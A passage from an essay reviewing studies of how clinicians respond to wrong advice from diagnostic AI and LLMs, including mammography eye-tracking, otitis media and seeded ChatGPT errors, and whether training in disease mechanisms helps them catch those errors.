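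A week later, the residents evaluated a case of either inflammatory bowel disease or viral hepatitis, supposedly for a separate study but actually to bring that disease to mind. They then diagnosed six new cases. Three resembled inflammatory bowel disease and three resembled viral hepatitis, but none was a case of either disease. The table gives average scores on a scale from 0 to 1, arranged by whether residents had trained on that group of diseases.

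| Residents' training | After a misleading case | No misleading case |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on this group of diseases | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Trained on the other group | 0.24 | 0.36 |

After a misleading case, residents who had trained on the relevant diseases scored 0.16 higher than those who had not (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.27) and gave the misleading disease as their answer half as often. Without a misleading case, the difference in scores was only 0.05 and could have been due to chance. Mamede and colleagues concluded that better knowledge had protected the residents against bias.

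The table supports a more cautious conclusion. Two hours of training probably made the residents better at diagnosing these diseases, but it is less certain that it also made them harder to mislead. Training seems to have helped more after a misleading case, by 0.16 compared with 0.05, but the difference between those gains could be chance. The paper does not report a test of that difference by name, but comparing the two groups' overall averages amounts to the same test (p = 0.17), because each average combines cases the group had trained on with cases it had not.

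Mamede and colleagues' second experiment gives clearer evidence. They had 62 internal medicine residents in Rotterdam diagnose eight cases, four of which looked like diseases the residents had just seen. The researchers then measured the residents' knowledge by showing them findings and giving them two seconds to decide whether each belonged to a particular disease. Only findings that distinguish similar diseases counted towards the score.

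On the four misleading cases, the less knowledgeable half of the residents gave the earlier disease as their answer 0.97 times on average, compared with 0.35 times for the more knowledgeable half. On the other four cases, the halves hardly differed, at 0.61 and 0.52. Both halves spent about 79 seconds on each misleading case, so the more knowledgeable residents did not do better by thinking for longer. The halves had similar clinical experience, but they might have differed in other ways because the researchers measured knowledge rather than assigning it.

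Together, the experiments suggest that bias and missing knowledge are compatible explanations of diagnostic error. An irrelevant earlier case can mislead a doctor, as Croskerry would expect, but it is less likely to mislead one who knows which features distinguish the diseases. However, neither experiment taught or tested mechanisms, and a resident could memorise that a finding suggests hepatitis without knowing why. Learning mechanisms may help doctors recognise distinguishing features, since students in the massage therapy experiment who learned causes became better at picking them out.

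### A tool's mistake about low sodium

A hypothetical 72-year-old woman comes to hospital weak and unsteady after four days of diarrhoea. She takes an antidepressant. Her blood sodium is 121 millimoles per litre (mmol/L), well below the normal range of about 135 to 145, and her urine is concentrated. An LLM proposes the syndrome of inappropriate antidiuretic hormone secretion (SIADH) and recommends drinking less. This is sensible because some antidepressants can cause SIADH and concentrated urine is typical of it. But her systolic blood pressure falls from 128 to 98 when she stands up, and her urine contains only 9 mmol/L of sodium.

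Antidiuretic hormone makes the kidneys retain water. In SIADH, the body releases it without a good reason, and the retained water dilutes the sodium in the blood. The extra water also slightly increases the volume of fluid in the body, and the kidneys respond by passing more sodium into the urine. A patient with SIADH should therefore maintain her blood pressure when she stands and have plenty of sodium in her urine, usually more than 30 mmol/L. This woman's blood pressure falls when she stands, and her urine sodium is low.

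Fluid loss explains her findings better. Diarrhoea has drained salt and water from her body, leaving too little circulating blood to maintain her blood pressure when she stands. Her kidneys are conserving nearly all the sodium they can, so little reaches her urine. Her body is also releasing antidiuretic hormone to retain water, an appropriate response to low blood volume. She has been drinking water and tea, which replace the lost water but not the salt, so her blood sodium has fallen. The concentrated urine that seemed to support SIADH fits this explanation equally well.

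The tool's advice to drink less could therefore harm her by worsening the fluid loss. She needs salt and water, probably through a drip. A clinician who understands the physiology can also foresee a danger in the right treatment. Once she has enough fluid, her body will stop releasing the hormone and her kidneys will shed water, so her blood sodium could rise too fast. Her doctors need to check it often.

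Maung (2016) argues in *The causal explanatory functions of medical diagnoses* that a diagnosis explains a patient's findings only if it identifies their cause and the doctor understands how that cause produces them. A statistical association is not enough. For example, calf pain is more common in people with a clot in the lung, but the lung clot does not explain the pain, because a clot in the leg causes both. The tool's mistake was similar. Low sodium in someone taking an antidepressant often goes with SIADH, but SIADH cannot readily explain this woman's blood pressure or urine sodium.

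The doctor could have noticed the conflict without this reasoning if she had memorised that urine sodium is usually above 30 mmol/L in SIADH. Understanding the mechanism helps most if she has forgotten the figure, or if the LLM defends its answer. Suppose she points out the urine result and the LLM attributes the low urine sodium to a low-salt diet. That is possible, but it would not explain why the patient's blood pressure falls on standing.

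The same reasoning can lead a doctor to override a correct answer. Another patient might have SIADH, eat almost no salt and take tablets that lower her blood pressure when she stands. Her results could look much the same, and a doctor who trusted the physiology too readily would reject the right diagnosis. Before overriding the tool, the doctor should ask about diarrhoea, diet and medicines.

Knowing physiology does not help doctors catch some other errors. Software might classify a mole as benign when a faint irregularity in its pigment points to melanoma. A doctor may know how melanoma produces that irregularity and still not see it. She needs a practised eye or a biopsy. An LLM might also recommend a treatment and cite a guideline that does not exist. Even if the treatment makes perfect physiological sense, the doctor has to look for the guideline to find out whether a professional society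 recommended it. Knowledge of mechanisms is therefore likely to be more useful for checking a diagnosis based on symptoms and blood tests than for checking how software has classified an image.

### From better diagnosis to catching errors

Doctors who learn disease mechanisms may diagnose better unaided and therefore catch more of a tool's errors. This argument has several premises, and the evidence for some is much weaker than for others.

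Learning mechanisms must first improve unaided diagnosis. The experiments support this for beginners learning a few similar diseases, although the melanoma study is an important exception. None tested teaching mechanisms to qualified doctors. Residents and consultants may gain less than beginners from learning more physiology because they already have illness scripts, or they may gain more because they can connect it to their patients.

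The improvement must also extend to the cases that the tool gets wrong. Encapsulation theory gives some reason for hope, since it predicts that doctors use science in difficult and unusual cases, where tools may also fail. But the massage therapy students only had to choose among four conditions they had just studied, while a doctor who doubts an LLM's diagnosis has to think of an alternative herself.

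She then has to use her knowledge with the tool's answer in front of her, and encapsulation could work against her. If experienced doctors return to mechanisms only when a case seems difficult, a confident diagnosis from the tool may make a difficult case seem easy. Mamede and colleagues cite research in which doctors who started with a wrong hypothesis treated neutral findings as support for it and ignored contrary ones. A wrong hypothesis from a tool could plausibly have the same effect.

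The experiments on availability bias are encouraging, because the doctors who knew more were harder to mislead. But the misleading information came from an earlier case involving someone else, which was no reason to change the diagnosis of the next patient. A diagnostic tool assesses the patient in question, and a good one is usually right. Doctors have sound reasons to take its output seriously, so they may find it considerably harder to resist when it is wrong.

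None of these experiments involved a tool, so they also cannot show whether knowledge of mechanisms affects the wrong-override rate. They therefore did not measure both knowledge of mechanisms and detection of a tool's errors in the same people.

The Rotterdam experiment comes closest, since it measured each resident's knowledge and resistance to a misleading influence. Researchers could adapt it by replacing the earlier cases with an LLM's suggestions, some correct and some wrong, and by testing whether residents can both recognise and explain a disease's findings. If residents who could explain the findings caught more errors than others who recognised them equally well, without overriding more correct suggestions, that would be good evidence that understanding mechanisms helps residents catch errors beyond the benefit of recognising findings.

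## Wrong and missing flags in imaging and other narrow tasks

Much of the research on how clinicians respond to a tool's mistakes uses narrow tasks, such as grading a mammogram or deciding whether a bone is broken. Each case has a few possible answers, so researchers can easily count errors. But clinicians often can't do much reasoning about disease mechanisms from a single image, so these studies test experience and attention better than they test first-principles training.

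### Why people check less

Complacency can begin sensibly, when a doctor spends less time checking a tool that is nearly always right and more time on other patients. But if her quicker checks miss a cancer at screening, she may not find out for a year or more, because the cancer can take that long to cause symptoms.

Workload makes this worse. Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that complacency appears when several tasks compete for attention. A search that software appears to have already done is easy to neglect.

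People also miss a target more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites research by Kunar and colleagues on computer marks in mammography. Accurate marks reduced the effect, but inaccurate ones led people to miss more cancers.

Cancers are much rarer among the mammograms that a good tool leaves unflagged. In MASAI, the Swedish screening trial, there were about 8 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, including those found before the next screening round. Suppose that, among 1,000 such women, a tool flags 90% of the cancers and 100 healthy women. About 893 mammograms are then unflagged, and on average they contain 0.8 cancers. A radiologist reading without the tool would see a cancer in about 1 in 125 mammograms, compared with about 1 in 1,100 of the unflagged ones. If the low-prevalence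 effect applies here, she will be worst at finding cancers in the images where the tool has missed them.

In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, recalls that American hospitals widely adopted an earlier generation of computer-aided detection for mammograms, and that later studies of hundreds of thousands of women did not find the expected benefit. Most accounts attribute this to the software's technical limits, but Pesapane also blames how doctors read alongside it. That is plausible, but a disappointing average result cannot show whether the software or its users were at fault. To tell the two apart, researchers have to control when the tool is wrong.

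### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to assign a BI-RADS category to each of 50 mammograms, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table combines the results with details of the radiologists' experience from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

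| Group | Radiologists | Average time reading mammograms | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 10.8 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience mattered mainly when the AI's suggestions were wrong, and even then the very experienced radiologists gave the right category less than half the time. When the suggestions were right, a beginner with five months' practice scored almost as well as a radiologist with more than a decade. A hospital that looked only at those cases could easily conclude that experience no longer mattered.

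These figures do not measure the harm done by wrong advice, because the radiologists never read the mammograms without suggestions. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers acknowledged this limitation.

Wrong advice probably did some harm, though. Inexperienced radiologists were especially prone to follow suggestions that were too high, averaging 4.0 on the researchers' measure of this bias, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced group and 1.2 for the very experienced. Difficult mammograms alone would not explain why mistakes followed the direction of the advice. But without a baseline, it is impossible to tell how much of the inexperienced group's 60-point gap was caused by the wrong advice.

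The missing baseline also makes the effect of experience hard to interpret. The very experienced radiologists may have been better at resisting bad advice, or just better at grading those 12 mammograms. If, for example, they would have scored 70% without the AI and the beginners 45%, wrong suggestions lowered each group's score by about 25 points.

The radiologists' value as overseers is easier to estimate. The suggestions were right for 28 of the last 40 mammograms, so by the earlier formula a radiologist improves on them only if her catch rate is more than 2.3 times her wrong-override rate. If the averages in the table apply to those 40 mammograms, the very experienced group had a ratio of about 2.6 and would have scored 71%, barely above the 70% from accepting every suggestion. The inexperienced group had a ratio of about 1 and would have scored 62%. A real tool should be right far more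 than 70% of the time, so both groups would need a ratio well above 2.3 to improve on it.

Beliefs about the tool probably contributed. Inexperienced radiologists gave the supposed AI a median rating of 9 out of 10 for accuracy and rated their own grading at 2 out of 10. Anyone who believed both ratings would sensibly defer to the tool, but they evidently had not noticed how often it was wrong, which was on 12 of 50 mammograms. They may also have examined later images less closely. According to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), average reading time fell during the experiment, though radiologists also get faster as they learn unfamiliar software.

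A more recent Milan experiment led by Pesapane found a smaller difference between junior and senior doctors. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category, enough to make them wrong but still plausible. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that the radiologists followed 65 of 180 altered recommendations (36.1%) when they saw the AI's advice before making their own decision. The rate was 41.7% for the two least experienced radiologists and 30.0% for the two most experienced. That is a difference of seven decisions, so one unusually trusting junior could account for it.

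Wrong advice can also affect treatment when the doctor has graded the image correctly. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents saw incorrect estimates of breast-cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases where they had chosen the right BI-RADS category, they still changed the patient's management to follow the wrong estimate. Scoring only the category would have missed these errors.

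### Eardrums, fractures and autism

Hedman and colleagues did measure a baseline in their Swedish study of middle-ear disease. All 259 doctors and medical students diagnosed 21 photographs alone, then immediately diagnosed them again with advice. The table gives their average accuracy on the three photographs for which the advice was wrong.

| Clinical experience | Participants | Without advice | With wrong advice |
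|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 73 | 35% | 17% |
| 5 years or less | 78 | 40% | 24% |
| 6 to 10 years | 74 | 42% | 27% |
| 11 years or more | 34 | 56% | 36% |

As in the mammography experiment, the most experienced doctors did best with wrong advice. They led the students by 19 points, but they had led by 21 points with no advice. Wrong advice lowered their accuracy by 20 points, slightly more than for any other group. As a share of their starting accuracy, they lost less than the students, just over a third compared with about half. Experience had made doctors better at recognising ear disease, but it is much less clear that it made them better at resisting the tool's wrong advice.

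Participants were not good at telling helpful advice from harmful advice either. They ended up with a wrong diagnosis in 174 of the 322 cases (54%) where wrong advice contradicted their correct one, and switched to the right diagnosis in 784 of the 1,530 cases (51%) where correct advice contradicted their wrong one.

This comparison is a little unfair to the participants, because the photographs with wrong advice were harder. Even before seeing the advice, they were less sure of their answers to these, with an average confidence of 3.2 on a six-point scale compared with 4.0 for the others. An unsure doctor has a good reason to follow a tool that is usually right. She also could not check the advice against the patient's history, because every photograph came with the same story about an 18-month-old boy with earache and a three-day cold, so she could only look again at the eardrum.

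Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, studied 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers, the staff who take X-rays. Each judged three examinations of a hand, arm or elbow, first alone and then with the AI's feedback. The AI had done well in laboratory tests but was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations in the study, little better than chance.

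The AI's feedback improved accuracy in both groups, except when the AI was wrong. Students also did not benefit on X-rays that contained an abnormality, where they arguably had the most to learn. All participants reported less trust in the AI by the end.

The most striking difference between trainees and qualified doctors comes from a study of autism diagnosis, but it is based on very few decisions. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 21 clinicians written records of real children. Their software underlined behaviour relevant to autism and suggested whether the child met the diagnostic criteria. Each clinician assessed four children, two with the software's help and two without it.

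The published percentages imply that the software gave wrong advice in only ten decisions. Trainees got all four of theirs wrong, while clinicians who had completed their training got four of six right (66.67%). The fully trained clinicians did worse when the advice was correct (56.25% right). This is more likely to be due to chance, or to the children with wrong suggestions being easier for them to assess, than to the advice itself.

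Still, the task was better suited than the imaging studies to testing whether medical training helps, because a written record contains details that a clinician can compare with the software's conclusion. A larger version of this experiment could show whether clinicians who understand child development use those details to catch the software's mistakes.

Breast-screening programmes often have a second radiologist review the first one's reading of a mammogram. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the first reader was sometimes a radiologist and sometimes a commercial AI. The second reader's odds of overturning a wrong reading were about twice as high when it came from the AI, contrary to the usual worry that clinicians defer too much to machines.

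Suspicion of machines might explain that, but the researchers concealed the first reader's identity in some cases, so the AI's mistakes may also have looked stranger than a colleague's. Despite the extra overturning, unadjusted final accuracy was lower when the AI read first, partly because the AI was less accurate than the human first readers (80.8% compared with 85.0%).

### When the tool does not flag a cancer

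Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, studied ten readers from the NHS breast-screening programme with a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms alone, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. Cameras tracked their eyes in both rounds. The researchers chose the mammograms so that the AI would often be wrong. It missed 14 of the 40 cancers and wrongly flagged 14 of the 20 women without cancer.

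On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it. A typical reader went from finding 10 of the 14 to finding five or six. The readers had found most of these cancers without help, so the cancers were not especially hard for people to detect. This is stronger evidence of harm than the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, because it compares each reader's own results with and without the tool.

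The study is not conclusive, because the tool was always on in the second round and no control group read the mammograms twice without it. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) also reports that the readers had little experience of working with AI. Daily use might teach them which cancers the tool tends to miss, or make them rely on the tool more.

The readers' median specificity, the share of healthy women they correctly cleared, rose from 21% to 39% for the 14 healthy women whom the AI wrongly flagged. The wrong flags seem to have helped, which is not what we would expect from simple automation bias.

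The scores beside the flags may explain it. The tool flagged any region with a suspicion score of at least 10 out of 100, so many flags would have carried low scores. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one healthy woman's mammogram with three flagged areas, two scored at 35% and one at 10%. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked an area when they read it alone, but only two did with the AI. They may have taken a low score to mean that the area was probably harmless. Alternatively, the readers may have become less willing to recall anyone in the second round, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity without changing their ability to recognise cancer.

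The eye-tracking data help somewhat in choosing between these explanations. A radiologist can miss a cancer because she never looks at it, because she looks but does not recognise it, or because she sees it and decides it is harmless. Her eye movements might show which of these happened, which her diagnosis alone cannot. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers fixated 0.44 times per second with the tool and 0.47 times without it. On the healthy women whom the AI wrongly flagged, readers' average fixation shortened from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds with the tool.

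Pesapane's claim that the eye-tracking explains the missed cancers seems too strong. Fixations became only about 6% less frequent, while sensitivity fell by nearly half. An average fixation rate also doesn't show whether a reader looked at the cancer itself, since she could fixate just as often on the wrong part of the breast.

According to Hall, readers' gaze changed only when the AI was wrong. This is puzzling, because a reader looking at an unmarked breast cannot know whether the tool has missed a cancer or there is none to find. If missing flags make people search less, they should do so in both cases. But the study included only six healthy women whom the AI correctly left unflagged, so it could easily have failed to detect the same change in their cases.

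In another eye-tracking study, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Gommers and colleagues found that radiologists using AI spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. Hall (2025) reports that 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms, and that a summary measure of their ability to separate cancers from healthy breasts rose by 4% with AI, with no difference in sensitivity, specificity or reading time. The researchers called the search more efficient, which is fair as long as the AI has marked the right places. If the cancer is elsewhere in the breast, spending less time looking there could lead radiologists to miss it.

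Software does not always narrow the search. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a pilot study of chest X-rays, radiologists using on-screen marks found lesions sooner but spent longer on each image and searched more of the lungs. The effect may depend on the display and the organ, so a hospital should not assume that a new tool will change its radiologists' attention the way a mammography tool did.

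### How a tool can help on average

The trials that justify using these tools did not deliberately introduce AI errors. In MASAI, radiologists using AI found more cancers than pairs of radiologists without it, and Sánchez reports that they did so with 44% less screen-reading work. To check whether radiologists using AI also missed more cancers, the researchers counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 with standard reading. The difference could be due to chance, but it gives no sign of harm. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

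Trials in colonoscopy have also found benefits. Doctors use the procedure to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. In a trial of 685 patients by Repici and colleagues, doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients when software marked suspicious spots on the live video, compared with 40.4% without it. The improvement came mostly from small adenomas. Wang and colleagues found a rise from 20.3% to 29.1% in 1,058 patients. Neither trial tested whether fewer patients later developed cancer. The gains were measured with the software on, so they do not show how well doctors would do after it was switched off.

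Doctors' willingness to change their minds after seeing an AI's reading can both help and harm. Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, showed chest X-rays to 231 emergency doctors in Turkey. The doctors judged whether there was a pneumothorax (air that has leaked into the space around the lung) and then saw the AI's reading. In subtle cases they initially answered "no" 339 times, and in 211 of these they chose to order a CT scan after the AI marked a pneumothorax.

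Every AI reading in that study was correct, so it doesn't show how doctors respond to errors. Doctors who change their minds this readily might also do so in response to a false mark. However, these doctors responded by ordering a CT scan, which checks the AI's answer. A false mark would probably have led to an unnecessary scan, with some radiation, but not necessarily to a wrong diagnosis.

The otitis media study shows how average accuracy can improve even though wrong advice lowers it in some cases. Accuracy rose from 67% to 83% on the 18 photographs with correct advice and fell from 41% to 25% on the three with wrong advice. Both changes were 16 points, but correct advice was six times as common, so overall accuracy rose from 64% to 75%. That was still below the 86% participants would have scored by accepting every suggestion.

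The same arithmetic applies to cancer screening. Let m be the share of cancers that a tool misses. Let G be the increase in a reader's sensitivity on the cancers it flags, and L the decrease on those it misses. With the tool she finds more cancers overall if:

(1 − m)G > mL

Suppose the tool misses 10% of cancers, and the reader's sensitivity on those falls by 32 percentage points because the tool didn't flag them, as it did for the NHS readers. Out of 100 cancers, she then misses about three that she would have caught without the tool. To make up for this, the tool's flags have to raise her sensitivity on the other 90 by only about 3.6 points. If the tool misses 30% of cancers, its flags have to raise her sensitivity on the rest by nearly 14 points. The 32-point loss comes from an artificial test and may not hold in a clinic, but the example illustrates how easily the benefits of a good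 tool can outweigh a serious weakness in oversight.

Pesapane contrasts the NHS eye-tracking study with another from the same month, in which AI brought general radiologists' cancer detection closer to that of breast specialists. He argues that both results depend on the human reader. A simpler explanation is that one study looked specifically at cancers the AI had missed, while the other reported overall detection. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes the same pattern in pathology, where a tool improved readers' overall performance but led them to follow wrong suggestions on hard cases.

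A hospital could reasonably adopt AI for mammography based on the MASAI trial, but the trial is not evidence that its radiologists would catch the cancers the AI missed. Overall results can be good even if radiologists catch only a small share of the AI's mistakes, provided that it makes few.

### What seniority can and cannot show about training

Senior clinicians usually coped better with wrong advice in these studies. Doctors acquire many things besides medical training over a career, and each could account for some of the difference.

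The most obvious advantage experienced doctors have is the number of cases they have seen. A radiologist who has read mammograms for a decade has compared thousands of breasts, and she may recognise a harmless cyst without thinking about how cysts form. Such practice could explain why the most experienced doctors in the otitis media study did better than the others before they saw any advice.

Confidence also changes with seniority. In the Dratsch experiment, the inexperienced radiologists were much less confident in their own grading than their senior colleagues were. Two doctors with the same knowledge could respond differently to wrong advice if one was more willing to believe the mistake was hers.

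Senior doctors may also trust tools less. Leroy and colleagues cite research in which non-experts preferred an algorithm's judgement to a person's, but experts did not. Distrust protects doctors from wrong advice but can also lead them to reject correct advice, as apparently happened with the dermatologists who rejected nearly all the advice they needed. Distrust cannot fully explain the mammography results, because the very experienced radiologists gave the right category slightly more often than the others when the suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, they still followed them, or otherwise failed to find the right answer, more than half the time, which would be unlikely if they had ignored the tool.

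Selection may also affect the results. Radiologists who struggle with mammograms may move to other work, so those who remain after 10 years may have been better from the start. Volunteers for a study of AI may also be unusually interested in it or unusually sceptical of it. The Dratsch experiment had only five very experienced radiologists and the Milan one had two, so a few such people could change the result.

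Experience seems to protect against some AI errors more than others. Very experienced radiologists in the Dratsch experiment were much less inclined than beginners to follow suggestions that were too high, and the experienced NHS readers cleared more healthy women despite wrong flags. But when the AI failed to flag cancers that those same NHS readers had previously found, they missed many of them. Experience may help more with judging a flagged area than with continuing to search an image that the AI has apparently cleared, perhaps because radiologists can only apply their knowledge to areas they have looked at.

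Senior clinicians may also know less basic science than students, who have studied it more recently. The Swedish students lost the largest share of their accuracy to wrong advice, but this is weak evidence against first-principles training. They had only a photograph and the same short history every time, so knowing why fluid collects behind an eardrum was of little use to them.

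## Wrong answers from language models

A written case usually gives a clinician more to reason about than an image does. If learning disease mechanisms helps clinicians catch a tool's errors, the benefit should be easiest to find with LLMs, which work from the same written case.

### Why a written diagnosis is hard to check

A hypothetical 58-year-old woman is tired and constipated, and her blood calcium is high. An LLM proposes primary hyperparathyroidism, in which a gland in the neck releases too much parathyroid hormone, raising blood calcium. It gives four reasons: the disease is a common cause of high calcium, she once had a kidney stone, her phosphate is low, and she feels tired.

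Her doctor can confirm all four reasons in a minute, but the diagnosis is wrong. Her parathyroid hormone is far below normal. High calcium usually suppresses the hormone, so a low level means her glands are responding properly and something else is raising the calcium. The cause could be cancer, since some tumours release a protein that acts like the hormone and also lowers phosphate.

The LLM's answer left out the hormone level, so the doctor could not have found the mistake by checking the reasons it gave. She had to ask what else could cause high calcium and which result would distinguish the causes, the same reasoning she would have needed to diagnose the patient herself. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education and AI, reports that people defer to a tool more as its output becomes harder to verify. The review also notes that written reasons do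 not reliably reduce this deference and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues describe an experiment in which they rewarded 257 medical students for accurate diagnoses and gave some of them explanations with the AI's advice. The explanations raised accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the advice was correct and lowered it by 4.6 points when the advice was wrong. Both effects are small, but they suggest that the explanations made the advice more persuasive without helping students judge whether it was right.

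Citations might make an LLM's answers safer to use, because a doctor can read the source. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, with 46 physicians in dermatology, 43 of whom had finished residency. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw an LLM's answer with passages from guidelines, textbooks and case reports. The physicians judged whether each passage supported the LLM's answer and could then change their own.

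In 48 decisions, the physician started with the right answer and the LLM was wrong. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of the 25 decisions where none of the passages seemed to support the LLM's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one did.

The researchers did not assign supportive passages at random, so the results do not prove that the citations misled the physicians. Some physicians may have accepted the answer first and then read the passage generously, although the researchers had told them to judge the two separately. Questions where a source seemed to support the wrong answer may also have been harder. Still, a citation is clearly not enough to protect a doctor who misreads it, and reading it correctly takes medical knowledge.

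### Seeded errors in ChatGPT's advice

The best-known trial of wrong LLM advice is by Qazi and colleagues, who released it as a preprint in 2025 and published it in *NEJM AI* in 2026. The preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, describes 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI-literacy course on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically.

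The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six short written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional resources. The researchers randomly assigned half of the physicians to receive the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, they inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three reviewers, who did not know which group a physician was in, scored each answer for its list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

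| Result | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six vignettes | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages include the three vignettes on which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the physicians offered wrong advice chose the correct leading diagnosis about 62% of the time on the other three, compared with 90.5% in the control group. That would be a large drop, but they would still usually have got the diagnosis right despite the error. However, some of them never saw the errors, because only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

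The trial is good evidence that physicians can still be misled by wrong advice after 20 hours of AI-literacy training. But because all the physicians in it had taken the course, it can't show whether the training helped.

The trial also had no group working without ChatGPT, so it is unclear whether the errors made participants less accurate than they would have been unaided or only removed the benefit of using it. The same team's later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested warning signals with a newer version of ChatGPT, but its control group also had the LLM's advice.

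### Is the problem peculiar to machines?

Laura Zwaan, Adam Rodman and Taro Shimizu have objected that Qazi and colleagues observed the ordinary effect of wrong information, not a bias specific to advice from machines. A doctor would also do worse if a laboratory sent her another patient's blood results, but that would not show that she was biased towards laboratories.

The objection is right about a real weakness in the trial's design. According to the registry entry, Veeva's *Automation bias in physician LLM diagnostic reasoning*, the researchers planned to treat a larger gap in scores between the groups as a sign of stronger automation bias. But a gap would appear even if physicians gave ChatGPT only as much weight as it deserved.

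Suppose a doctor is right 75% of the time and has good reason to think that ChatGPT is right 90% of the time on similar cases. They disagree about a patient, and one of them must be right. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that ChatGPT is right and she is wrong is 0.90 × 0.25, or 22.5%. The chance of the reverse is 0.10 × 0.75, or 7.5%. ChatGPT is three times as likely to be right, so she should defer to it unless something about the patient suggests otherwise. This is a sound policy even though she will sometimes accept a wrong answer.

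Now suppose ChatGPT is right only half the time, the upper limit for the altered recommendations. The odds become three to one in her favour, so she should usually keep her own diagnosis. Her mistake would be to overestimate the tool's accuracy, and six vignettes would give her little chance to learn how accurate it is.

The most direct way to test whether it matters that advice comes from an AI is to label the same advice as coming from an AI or from a person. *Do as AI say* did this with chest X-rays. People had written all of the advice, as *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) explains. In *Do as AI say*, radiologists performed about 40% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and doctors in internal and emergency medicine performed about 38% better. The label made no significant difference to accuracy in either group.

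This supports Zwaan and her colleagues, since wrong advice can mislead doctors just as badly when they think a colleague wrote it. But the experiment was not precise enough to rule out a moderate effect of the label, and later research with the same materials found one. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, where all the advice was correct, physicians were more accurate when they believed it came from an AI.

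Doctors' opinions of the advice did not reliably predict how they used it. In the original experiment, radiologists rated advice labelled as coming from an AI lower in quality than advice labelled as coming from a human, yet the label did not significantly change their accuracy. Doctors who say they are sceptical of AI may therefore be no less likely to be misled by its mistakes.

A label also captures only some of the differences between an LLM and a colleague. A colleague may hesitate, admit that she has never seen the disease, or ask to examine the patient. An LLM can produce a polished case for a wrong diagnosis in seconds, at any hour, and the same mistake can reach thousands of doctors. These problems can arise without any special bias towards machines, and a hospital has to deal with the errors either way. The objection matters more for training, because if the problem is wrong information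 in general, teaching doctors about AI may help less than teaching them to test a diagnosis from any source.

### Students who know some medicine

Many medical students use LLMs before they know enough to check the answers. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 111 students who had not begun their main clinical placements to three groups of 37. All answered 25 multiple-choice questions modelled on the US medical licensing examination. One group had no help, another read correct AI-generated explanations, and the third read explanations that the researchers had made plausible but wrong. The wrong explanations often began with accurate premises.

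The table gives the results reported by Solan (2026) in *Study: AI misinformation 'significantly' lowers diagnostic accuracy in novice medical students*. Confidence is on a three-point scale.

| Result | No explanation | Correct explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 21% | 23% | 9% |
| Average confidence | 1.42 | 1.90 | 1.92 |
| Share of wrong answers that matched the option promoted by the misleading explanation | 25% | 30% | 70% |

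Unlike the trial by Qazi and colleagues, this one had an unaided group, so it shows that wrong explanations made students do worse than they would have alone. They also made students more confident. Students given correct explanations were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, but those given misleading ones were about equally confident either way, so they could no longer use doubt as a sign of a possible mistake.

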